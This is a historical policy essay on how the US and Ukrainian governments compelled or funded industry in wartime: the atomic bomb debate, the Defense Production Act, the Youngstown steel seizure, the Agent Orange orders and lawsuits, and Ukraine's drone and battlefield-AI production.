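In 1945 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected as a group to a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Their main work was finished by then, so they had more time to think about its consequences than their colleagues at Los Alamos. On 11 June a committee under James Franck, a German refugee who had served in Haber's gas unit in the First World War, sent a report to Stimson's office. The committee argued that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for long, that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise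 attack would lose the Americans the trust they needed to reach one. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the Allied nations. It also pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that the public would object if it did, even to shorten the war.

Stimson's advisers had already recommended on 1 June using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. They asked four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to consider a demonstration. On 16 June the four replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. A demonstration might fail, and the country had material for very few bombs.

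Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, which 70 Chicago scientists had signed by 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer opposed circulating the petition at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the order to drop the bomb. Truman was still on his way home from the Potsdam conference and almost certainly did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

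Faster delivery would probably not have changed the decision. Truman and his advisers hoped the bomb would end the war before American troops had to invade Japan, and the project had cost about $2 billion. The scientists also disagreed. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that July, only 2 percent wanted to keep the bomb out of the war entirely. The most popular option, with 46 percent, was a vaguely worded "military demonstration in Japan" before a full attack. Stimson himself objected to bombing Kyoto, Japan's old capital, and had it removed from the list of targets.

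Timing also weakened the scientists' position. The companies that disliked Bush's patent terms in 1940 refused to sign until he changed them. The Chicago scientists objected after handing over the plutonium process, when they had nothing left to withhold.

### A civilian commission

Scientists had more influence on policy once the war was over. In October 1945 Congress took up a bill, drafted by War Department lawyers, that would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Bush and Oppenheimer supported it. Younger scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and other sites went to Washington to lobby against it, and they formed the organisation that became the Federation of American Scientists. The bomb was now public knowledge, and members of Congress wanted the physicists to explain it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December,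 and Truman backed it.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a commission of five civilians. On 1 January 1947 the commission took over the laboratories and factories of the army's secret bomb project, the country's supply of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the bombs themselves.

News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada became public in February 1946, while the Senate was still working on the bill, and the final law was much stricter about secrecy than McMahon had intended. It made all information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and it allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. It also gave a military committee the right to see the commission's weapons work and appeal its decisions. The law ended the exchange of atomic secrets with Britain, which Roosevelt and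 Churchill had agreed on during the war without telling Congress. Unlike the car factories, atomic energy stayed under tight state control after the war, which supports the ratchet that Higgs described.

Under civilian control, the Atomic Energy Commission still spent most of its money on weapons, and the country had about 300 by 1950. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. A majority of the commissioners agreed, but Truman overruled them in January 1950.

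Civilian control over the finished bombs lasted slightly longer. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the armed forces asked for custody of them and Truman refused. In April 1951, a few months after Chinese troops had driven the American army out of North Korea, he transferred nine to the air force.

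## Korea and Vietnam: the Defense Production Act, the steel seizure and Agent Orange

Congress passed the Defense Production Act while the American army was retreating in Korea. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and took Seoul in three days. The first American troops to arrive were too few and too lightly armed to stop North Korean tanks. On 19 July, the day before Taejon fell, President Truman asked Congress for money and for powers over industry. He signed the Act on 8 September, when the Americans and their allies held only the south-eastern corner of the country, around the port of Pusan.

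Much of the law revived powers over contracts and materials similar to those Congress had given Roosevelt in March 1942. Truman's advisers had recommended a large rearmament in April 1950, in a secret paper called NSC-68, but he had not approved it, and in May he had abolished the board that oversaw mobilisation planning. Without the war he would probably not have asked for such powers that year.

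At first Truman barely used his powers under the Defense Production Act. According to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history for the US Army War College, he set up agencies that autumn to watch wages and prices but left mobilisation decentralised, while shoppers hoarded food. The landing at Inchon on 15 September 1950 had turned the war around, and many people expected it to end soon. In late November China attacked in strength and drove the Americans out of North Korea within weeks. Truman declared a national emergency on 16 December. He created an Office of Defense Mobilization under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, to direct nineteen agencies, and in January 1951 the government froze wages and prices.

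This is some of the clearest evidence in these cases that a defeat can lead a government to use a power more widely. The law and the president were the same in October and December, and the main change was in the war. Inflation and panic buying had also been building since the summer, so Truman might have imposed some controls without the defeat, though probably not so many so quickly.

Even then, the government did not stop car production as it had in 1942. Wilson wanted to add military production to the civilian economy, and he promised that factories would make more cars in 1951 than in 1948. Shortages of copper, nickel and machine tools soon made this difficult. By the summer of 1951 the backlog of machine tool orders had reached 22 months.

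### The powers in the Act

The Act had seven parts, called titles. Three are still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

| Power | What it allows | In Korea | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Making a firm accept a defense order and fill it first | Common across military production | Routine, with roughly 300,000 Pentagon orders a year |
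| Allocation (Title I) | Deciding who gets scarce goods | Steel, copper and aluminium | Rare |
| Requisition (Title II) | Taking equipment and materials | Not the route Truman chose for the steel mills | Expired in 1953 |
| Subsidy (Title III) | Loans and purchases that expand production | New plants and mines | Frequent |
| Economic controls (Titles IV to VI) | Limits on wages, prices and credit, and settlement of labour disputes | Extensive | Expired in 1953 |
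| Information (Title VII) | Demanding records and inspecting premises | Data for planning production | Mostly surveys of industry |

Under the current regulations, a priority order rated DO goes ahead of all civilian orders, and one rated DX goes ahead of both DO-rated and civilian orders. Eisenhower used the highest priority for long-range missiles, and Carter's administration gave it to the M1 tank. A firm that receives a rated order has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it. It cannot charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. It puts the same rating on its orders to suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

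The firm has some grounds for refusing. It must reject an order it cannot fill by the requested date, and say when it could deliver. It may reject an order if the customer will not accept its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. These last two exceptions bear on whether the Pentagon could have carried out its threat to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026.

A person who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a large company, but individual managers can go to prison, and the government can also ask a court to order the firm to comply. Refusing a demand for information carries similar penalties. The Biden administration used the power to demand information in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January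 2025.

Allocation is the power that comes closest to letting the government run an industry. In 1951 the government revived a wartime scheme that gave each military supplier a share of the country's steel, copper and aluminium. Civilian firms had to compete for what was left. Many could not get enough, so Wilson extended the scheme to them. The government has seldom allocated materials so broadly since. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the power to keep some masks and gloves from leaving the country.

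Firms that obey get some protection. Section 707 provides that nobody is liable for damages resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Firms clearly need this protection when they serve the military first and deliver late to someone else. In one case Bell describes, a company called Elser neglected a contract for lifts in a Veterans Administration building because it was making lifts for missile silos. The agency tried to recover damages but gave up because of the Act.

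The protection does not make up for lost business. Around 1980 the government made the toolmaker Kearney and Trecker serve Lockheed first, probably for the secret F-117 stealth aircraft. Rolls-Royce then cancelled a $625,000 order because the machines it had ordered were late. Kearney sued the government and lost, because the court held that the government had frustrated a contract but had not taken the company's property.

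### The steel mills

The steel dispute of 1952 began with the Act's price controls. The steel companies' contracts with their union were due to expire at the end of 1951. In March 1952 a government wage board recommended a raise of 26 cents an hour. The companies said they would need to charge $12 more for a ton of steel, far more than the controls allowed. Truman thought their profits could cover a reasonable raise. Wilson thought the raise was too generous and resigned.

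The union planned to strike on 9 April. The evening before, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them, and the workers stayed at their jobs.

Truman argued that the seizure was a military necessity. His defense secretary, Robert Lovett, swore that the army in Korea was using ammunition to spare soldiers' lives and that any interruption in steel production would endanger troops. By then the war was a stalemate. Truce talks had begun the previous July, and both sides were fighting over hills with heavy artillery. Shell production was a reasonable worry, but American forces were no longer in danger of being driven into the sea, as had seemed possible in 1950.

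Truman also had legal alternatives. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed him to seek a court order delaying a strike for 80 days. He thought this unfair to the union, which had already postponed its strike for 99 days at his request. The Defense Production Act let him requisition property, but only through a formal procedure that the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". He therefore relied on his general powers under the Constitution.

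The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from a law or from the Constitution, and that neither had authorised the seizure. Bell's summary, that the ruling denied the president any constitutional authority to seize private property on national defense grounds, is a little too broad. The Court did not deny that Congress could authorise seizures, and several justices in the majority left open what a president might do in a worse emergency if Congress had been silent. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought the danger in Korea justified keeping the mills open until Congress could act.

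Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with the approval of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events.
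3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed three laws on how the government could take over property or delay a strike in such cases, and Truman had used none of them. As Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941, but he did not think this bound him as a judge. He suspected that the men who wrote the Constitution had feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

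Youngstown protects firms less than its reputation suggests. A president who uses the Defense Production Act as Congress wrote it is in Jackson's first category, where presidential power is strongest. A firm resisting a priority order therefore has a much better chance if it can show that the order exceeds the Act than if it argues that the president lacks the power to issue it.

When the ruling ended the seizure, the union immediately went on strike and stayed out for 53 days. By mid-July steel stocks were dangerously low for both the military and civilian industry. The president's economic advisers estimated that the country had lost 20 million tons of steel, about a fifth of a normal year's output, and 520,000 cars. Workers lost between $600 million and $700 million in wages. On 24 July Truman helped broker a settlement that gave the workers an extra 21.5 cents an hour and let the companies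 raise prices by $5.20 a ton.

The strike caused the shortage Truman had predicted, but it was less devastating than he had feared and did not bring the disaster at the front that Lovett had warned of. Civilian customers took much of the loss. Lovett might have been right about a longer strike, since stocks were falling quickly at the end. But the army could evidently manage for seven weeks, long enough to bargain or ask Congress for a new law. The final deal was also the kind of compromise on wages and prices that the government might have accepted in April.

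### Compulsory orders for a herbicide

From 1961 to 1971, American forces in Vietnam sprayed herbicides to strip the forests that hid enemy troops and to destroy crops. The most widely used was Agent Orange, a roughly equal mixture of the weedkillers 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, named after the coloured band on its drums. Manufacturing 2,4,5-T produced small amounts of dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant.

The growth of the war, rather than any single defeat, prompted the compulsory orders. By September 1966 the air force needed more herbicide than all of American industry could make. In December the command in Vietnam warned that a shortage would have an unacceptable effect on operations, according to *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (Weinstein, 2004), a ruling by the federal judge who handled most of the lawsuits.

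The government then gradually took control of production. On 24 March 1967 the Commerce Department ordered Diamond, a chemical company with a plant in Newark, New Jersey, to deliver 30,600 gallons of Agent Orange a month, and 51,100 once it had enlarged the plant. These orders took up the plant's entire capacity for 2,4,5-T. Diamond had to report its production and stocks every month. The department also gave Diamond a priority rating for the equipment it needed to expand, and in May the government told the company to treat information about the work as classified.

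The government also controlled the raw material, tetrachlorobenzene. Diamond bought it from one supplier, Hooker Chemical, and the government allowed Hooker to sell it only to makers of Agent Orange. Weinstein concluded that any right to refuse the order would have been meaningless, because refusing would have forced the plant to close.

A smaller firm, the Wm. T. Thompson Company, declined to bid. Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996) reports that Thompson took the work only after the Pentagon threatened to draft its services under the Defense Production Act. It made 333,685 gallons of Agent Orange under contracts from 1967 and 1968, about two percent of the total, according to Judge Yock's ruling on its later claim for costs, *Wm. T. Thompson Co. v. United States*. Thompson knew little about the dangers at the time, so its reluctance was probably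 commercial. Brunner Mond, by contrast, said it had objected to purifying TNT at Silvertown because of the danger to people living nearby.

### What the makers and the government knew

Government doctors had known since 1949 that workers at a Monsanto plant making 2,4,5-T suffered from chloracne, a severe skin disease. By 1959 army scientists at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland knew that dioxin was the toxic by-product, had linked it to the disease and were assessing it as a possible chemical weapon. In 1963 a report for the Pentagon advised that the herbicides were safe in the weak solutions farmers used but could be hazardous in the concentrations that inexperienced soldiers might spray in a hurry, and the military used them undiluted.

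In April 1963 the army held a meeting at Edgewood about the toxicity of an earlier mixture, Agent Purple. Officials from several agencies and representatives of Dow Chemical and another manufacturer reviewed the evidence and decided that the spraying posed "no health hazard" to people or domestic animals.

Weinstein found that the government had always known more than the manufacturers. He based his account mainly on documents the manufacturers had submitted, and the question is less settled than his ruling suggests. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit treated what each side knew, and when, as disputed in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008). Yock noted that much of the government's knowledge was secret, but that some of the larger chemical companies had learned a good deal for themselves. Thompson knew much less than those companies did.

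At least two companies found ways to reduce the dioxin in their 2,4,5-T. The amount depended on how a company made the chemical, and Boehringer, a German firm, had developed a slower process that ran at a lower temperature. Dow had adopted that method or something like it by the time the government was taking all of the country's 2,4,5-T. Hercules learned of the health risk in 1965 and changed its process. From 1966 to 1970 its product contained no measurable dioxin, according to an appeals court opinion on the legal website Justia.

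The government's orders specified the herbicide's formula, purity and quantity but let the firms choose how to make it, so a manufacturer under compulsion could still make a cleaner product. The pressure for volume probably discouraged slower methods but did not rule them out, as Hercules showed. The government could have required every manufacturer to use a cleaner process but did not.

The military stopped using Agent Orange in 1970, after laboratory tests found that 2,4,5-T caused birth defects in mice. The Newark plant had also contaminated its own site and the Passaic River. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency chose a cleanup of the lower river that it expected to cost about $1.4 billion. Many firms had polluted the river, but Occidental, which inherited Diamond's liabilities, agreed to pay $165 million for the design work alone. As at Silvertown, people living near the plant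 had no say in the decision to run it at full capacity.

### The veterans' suit

In the late 1970s veterans began to sue nine manufacturers, blaming dioxin for cancers, birth defects and other illnesses. They could not sue the government, because the Supreme Court had held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that soldiers cannot claim damages from it for injuries connected with their service.

In May 1983 a judge dismissed the claims against Thompson and Hercules under the contractor defence, the rule that a firm is not liable for a product made to the government's design if it has disclosed the dangers it knows of. The case then passed to Weinstein, who brought both firms back in because the defence had to be decided at trial. On 7 May 1984, hours before the trial was due to start, the manufacturers agreed to pay $180 million, divided by market share. Hercules paid about $18.8 million, although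 its herbicide had been free of measurable dioxin for most of the period. Thompson paid about $3.1 million and had spent nearly as much on lawyers.

With interest, the settlement fund grew to about $330 million. Its administrators approved 52,220 of 105,817 individual claims, and the average payment was under $4,000. Judges thought the veterans' evidence that Agent Orange had caused their illnesses was weak, and the appeals court said the settlement was for nuisance value. In 1991 Congress told the Department of Veterans Affairs to presume that service in Vietnam had caused certain diseases, so veterans with those diseases no longer had to prove the link. Vietnamese citizens also sued the manufacturers, but American courts dismissed their case.

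In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court settled the conditions for the contractor defence. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the product must have matched them, and the firm must have warned the government of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. The Court added the third condition because the defence would otherwise reward firms for hiding risks.

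Veterans who fell ill after the fund had closed challenged the defence again. They argued that the contracts did not mention dioxin, so the firms could have used the cleaner process and met both the government's requirements and ordinary negligence law. The appeals court accepted that Dow's change of method raised a real question about whether the other firms could have done the same. But it ruled for the manufacturers in 2008, on the ground that the army had examined the herbicides' toxicity in 1963, found it acceptable and kept ordering them.

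That reasoning gives great weight to one meeting. The officials had considered Agent Purple two years before Hercules learned of the risk, and had concluded that the spraying was harmless. It is hard to see this as a decision to accept a known danger for a military advantage, the kind of judgment the defence exists to protect. The court's rule may still be sensible for weapons in general, since a firm could otherwise be liable for a risk the government had knowingly taken. In this case, it meant that a weak safety review protected the manufacturers as well as a good one would have.

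### Hercules v. United States

Hercules and Thompson also asked the government to repay what the lawsuits had cost them. Both argued that a customer who dictates a product's design implicitly guarantees that the design is safe. Thompson added that when the government forces a firm to make something, it implicitly promises to cover the consequences. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996).

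Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted, for the sake of argument, that the government had compelled Thompson, had known more than the company about the hazard and had largely taken over its processing facilities. He still found no promise to reimburse the company. Federal officials may not commit money that Congress has not provided, so a contracting officer was unlikely to have agreed to unlimited liability. The government's guarantee of its specifications meant only that the firm could make the product by following them. Section 707 gave a firm "immunity, not indemnity", meaning a defence in court but no right to reimbursement.

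Firms cannot even be sure that section 707 gives them immunity from claims by people their products have injured. The government argued that it protects firms only against customers whose orders they have delayed, and the Court did not need to decide the question.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, would have sent the case back for more evidence. He pointed out that a firm normally adds the price of a risk to its bid, which it cannot do if the government keeps the risk secret. Both sides might well have understood, then, that the government would bear the cost. He also thought that an official could legally have promised a limited sum. His argument is stronger for Thompson, which had declined the work and knew little, than for Hercules, which had learned of the danger by 1965 and went on to sign more contracts.

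A firm that receives a compulsory order for a hazardous product can therefore expect protection from claims by customers whose orders it fails to fill as a result. It has a good chance of defeating claims by injured people if the government approved the design, but it may spend years and millions of dollars doing so. Thompson took its first order in 1967 and lost its last appeal 29 years later. A firm should not expect the government to pay unless it has a written promise. Since 1971 a presidential order has set out how defense contractors can obtain one for unusually hazardous work, and a firm has the most bargaining power before production begins. It should also tell the government in writing everything it knows about the danger, because its legal defense may depend on that.

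The injured person is worse off than the firm. A soldier cannot sue the government, and may lose a suit against the manufacturer because the government approved the product. Vietnam veterans had to wait until about twenty years after the spraying ended for Congress to help them.

### The expiry dates

Congress built a check into the Act by making most of its powers temporary. During the Korean War, Congress had to renew them every year, and it used the renewals to bargain. In July 1951 business groups called the controls "un-American", and Congress refused Truman the stronger powers he wanted. It barred the government from building and running defense plants, and allowed companies to raise prices to cover higher costs. Congress renewed the Act again in June 1952, but cut the budgets of many agencies that enforced it. In 1953, as the war ended, Congress let four of the Act's seven titles lapse.

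This is poor evidence for the ratchet that Higgs described. Later events fit it better, because although Congress gave up the most intrusive powers within three years, it let the milder ones spread far beyond war. In 1974 President Ford's administration used the Act to give priority to materials for an oil pipeline in Alaska, the first time it was used for a civilian project. Congress widened the Act's definition of national defense to include energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. In 2018 FEMA used the Act 1,343 times.

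The trend has continued in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money was also going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, which favours free markets, complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries. Military shortages still prompt its use too. On 11 June President Trump invoked the Act over limited munitions capacity and weak supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The wording of his finding matches the section that lets competing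 firms cooperate without breaking antitrust law, so it does not by itself compel any firm to act.

The Act's expiry did not stop President George H. W. Bush from giving military orders priority during the Gulf War. Congress let the Act lapse in the autumn of 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and did not renew it until well after the war. In January 1991 Bush issued an order that recreated the priority system under other laws. The military used it to get satellite navigation equipment, computers and charcoal for gas masks, and had no serious shortages.

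Congress has still used renewals to change the Act. In 2009 it removed several limits on the subsidy power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172* describes a 2014 bill that restored some of those limits and renewed the Act until September 2019. The next renewal ran until 30 September 2025.

Well before that date, Congress had started to consider what should follow. A House subcommittee heard evidence from two congressional research analysts, Nicastro (2024) and Levin (2025), on the Act's history and the choices involved in renewing it. Since the 2025 deadline, Congress has extended the powers only for a short time. In September 2026, Phillips (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that the powers were due to expire that December.

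A lapse would end the power to issue new priority orders under the Act and to pay new subsidies. Section 707 would remain in force because it has no expiry date. The president could also still use a separate provision in the 1948 conscription law to place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over the plant of a firm that refuses.

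## Ukraine since 2022: shell shortages, drones and commercial suppliers

Ukraine's army flew small drones long before it ran short of shells. In 2014 it began using them to find targets and correct artillery fire in the war against Russian-backed forces in the east. By 2015 crews were dropping explosives from them, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish state research institute OSW. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the government prioritized drones to counter Russia's larger stock of tanks and aircraft. In early 2023 brigades formed companies that attacked with drones, and that April the government opened Brave1, an agency that funds and tests military technology.

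All this came before the failed counteroffensive of summer 2023 and the shell shortage of the following winter, so those setbacks did not start the move to drones. The invasion was itself a grave setback, though, and may have done so.

### Mines, shells and a million drones

Ukraine's counteroffensive began in June 2023 and soon stalled in Russian minefields up to 20 kilometres deep. In November General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the commander-in-chief, told *The Economist* that there would probably be "no deep and beautiful breakthrough" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review, *Ukraine’s top commander says war has hit a ‘stalemate’*). In an accompanying essay, *Modern Positional Warfare and How to Win in It* (2023), he compared the front to the trenches of the First World War. He asked for cheap decoy drones to overload Russian air defences, drones that catch other drones in nets, more jamming equipment,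 and jet engines from scrapped aircraft to clear mines lying on the surface.

Ukraine was already running out of shells. During the counteroffensive it had fired about 7,000 a day to Russia's 5,000, according to RUSI figures in The Telegraph's *From scones to drones* (2024). *The Peril of Ukraine's Ammo Shortage* (Watling, 2024) reported that in February 2024 Ukraine was rationed to about 2,000 a day, while Russia had some 10,000. Aid had stalled in the US Congress, and European factories could not fill the gap. Near Bakhmut, some howitzers were getting only smoke shells, according to Lee (2024) in *Hold, Build, and Strike*. Russia took the town of Avdiivka that February, and Watling thought the shortage had contributed.

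On 19 December 2023 President Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million first-person-view (FPV) drones the next year. The pilot of an FPV drone wears goggles that show the picture from its camera, and usually flies it into the target. Ukraine had made 50,000 that December, according to a minister quoted by the Kyiv Independent (2024), so making a million in a year meant raising the monthly rate by only about two-thirds.

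In *Ukraine's army chief*, an article for CNN in February 2024, Zaluzhnyi called for "a completely new state system of technological rearmament" within five months, citing falling support from allies, the allies' exhausted stocks of shells and Russia's larger pool of recruits. The article is good contemporary evidence that setbacks increased the demand for technology, though Zaluzhnyi was a general arguing for his own plans. Zelensky dismissed him a week later.

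Drone output grew quickly before, during and after the worst of the shell shortage. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts Ukraine's production of all kinds of drones at about 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. The government later claimed that its factories could make 10 million a year, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*, though that figure is for capacity, not orders. The shell shortage probably explains part of the jump in 2024, but it cannot explain the whole trend, which OSW also links to Russia's lasting advantage in artillery and Ukraine's shortage of soldiers.

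Drones did not replace the missing shells in time. Watling said that FPV drones cannot fly through strong jamming, struggle in bad weather, lose range in the cold and carry too small a charge for many of artillery's jobs. They worked best alongside guns that could destroy the jammers first. In April 2024 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also concluded that drones could not fully make up for the shortage (Hlushchenko, 2024, *Effective UAV deployment by Ukraine can't offset ammunition shortage, ISW states*). Congress approved new aid that month. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister later said that Russia's advantage in artillery had fallen from 7 to 1 at the start of the year to 5 to 1 (Associated Press, *Ukraine employs a flexible defense while waiting for new Western ammo*).

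Soldiers and volunteers did much of the early work on drones. Volunteers raised money for drones the army had not budgeted for, and small workshops, many in people's homes, assembled them. The senior command was slower, and the army set up the separate drone branch only in June 2024, four months after Zelensky ordered it. Its commander, Vadym Sukharevskyi, proposed combining the best drone units to control a strip of ground 10 to 15 kilometres deep. According to OSW, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who had replaced Zaluzhnyi, underrated drones and blocked the plan, which did not start until February 2025. The resistance at the top fits Posen's theory, but units in the field had adopted drones before civilian leaders pressed the generals to do so.

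### How a drone guides itself

An FPV pilot controls the drone over a radio link, which a jammer breaks by flooding the same frequencies with noise. OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75 percent of all drones on both sides in 2024. Many Russian jammers are portable sets that protect a vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, so a drone often loses its radio link just before it reaches the target.

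Ukrainian firms answered with software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews, describes a module from a company called The Fourth Law, which costs $50 to $100 and consists of a camera and a small computer board. It works like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand and looks for a target in the video.
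2. On seeing a truck, for example, the pilot flips a switch, and the software draws a red square around it.
3. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. A small neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline.
4. The drone hits the truck without needing the radio link.

Because the pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range, the jammer has little left to interrupt.

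CSIS reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, cutting the number of drones a crew needs per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. Nobody compared the same crews attacking the same targets with and without the software. Crews can lock on only once they have a clear view of a target, and many failed missions never get that far, so the figures may overstate the software's benefit. The gain is also smaller for the best pilots, who hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without help.

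A hit may not destroy the target, because the software aims at a vehicle as a whole, not at its weakest point. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets. Guided drones were also rare at first. In 2024 the army began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built that year. In October 2025, OSW still thought the technology needed more work before wide use.

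Jamming also caused problems for foreign suppliers. The American firm Skydio built its X2 drone to US Army requirements that dated from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern, and the drone used fixed frequencies. It performed badly in Ukraine and damaged the firm's reputation there. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites. The pressure to improve came more from a rival's countermeasure than from any lost battle, as the theory of competition between states would predict.

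### Russia chooses the cable

An older way to avoid jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by a cable that unwinds in flight. Soviet anti-tank missiles of the 1960s trailed a wire in the same way. A drone on a fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming and sends back a sharp picture, even from inside a building, but it costs more, is clumsier and carries less explosive.

Ukraine had fibre-optic drones in 2023 but dropped them to concentrate on AI. Russia first used them in the summer of 2024 and fielded them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Elite units such as Rubikon then took them to the front in Donetsk. Ukraine tested its own version in March 2025 and began deliveries in April. It also depends on China, which makes about 90 percent of the fibre on the market.

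This is the closest Ukrainian parallel to the reckless innovation that Kuo described. Under pressure, the army's designers bet on the more advanced technology and neglected a more ordinary one that already worked. Combat exposed their mistake within about a year, whereas British tank enthusiasts held on to theirs through more than a decade of peace.

In 2025 Russia used drones heavily against Ukrainian supply routes. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian soldier who said that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, so troops had to carry supplies in on foot. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* assessed that Ukraine had lost its earlier lead in adapting tactics. But in 2026 Rob Lee, the analyst who described the shell hunger, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine was "surging ahead" in some uses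 of small drones.

### Small models and large ones

The AI on these drones is much simpler than frontier AI. Companies train small models on small sets of images, often starting from free computer-vision software, so that the models can run on cheap chips and engineers can quickly retrain them when the Russians change their camouflage. If a frontier AI developer refused to work with Ukraine's army, it would hardly affect these drones.

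Larger systems behind the front help sort intelligence. One system, Griselda, transcribes intercepted Russian calls, reads soldiers' group chats that can bring thousands of messages a day, and puts the reported positions on the army's digital map. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts human labour by an estimated 99 percent. Other software searches drone video for Russian equipment and can recognise it in 2.2 seconds, according to *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* from UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet. Bondar's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* also lists mine clearance, training simulations and damage assessment as uses of AI.

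Much less is public about planning. Palantir has worked with Ukraine since 2022, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting there. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his claim covers all of Palantir's software, not just language models. CSIS expected that AI tools would "soon" propose which targets to attack first and with which weapons, which suggests that they did not generally do so at the time of its research. Ukraine's record is therefore good evidence about wartime pressure on technology firms in general, but weak on demand for frontier AI.

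### Brave1 and the battlefield data

Ukraine's government has relied more on funding than on compulsion. Brave1 gives grants, arranges trials and connects inventors with units that might use their products. The number of new companies registered in the aircraft industry, which includes drone makers, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, and the drone sector went from a loss of more than 2 billion hryvnias to a profit of more than 13.8 billion. Firms were entering the business so quickly that the state had little need to compel anyone. It blocked most arms exports but began to relax that policy in late 2025, and by 2026 Ukrainian drone defences were going to Gulf states.

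Wartime rules let the defence ministry approve equipment for service after shorter trials than full peacetime adoption requires. The ministry has also approved guidance modules separately from drones, so units can buy one module for use on many kinds of drone. Since 2025 units have earned points for hits confirmed on video and can spend them on drones in Brave1's online market. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* that the army received almost two and a half times as many FPV drones in 2025 as in 2024.

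The state's other asset is its footage of the war, which developers need to train models that recognise targets. In January 2026 Ukraine opened the Dataroom, a secure system built with Palantir where Ukrainian firms can train and test their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 firms had access, and some were working on detecting the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities (УНН, 2026, *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*).

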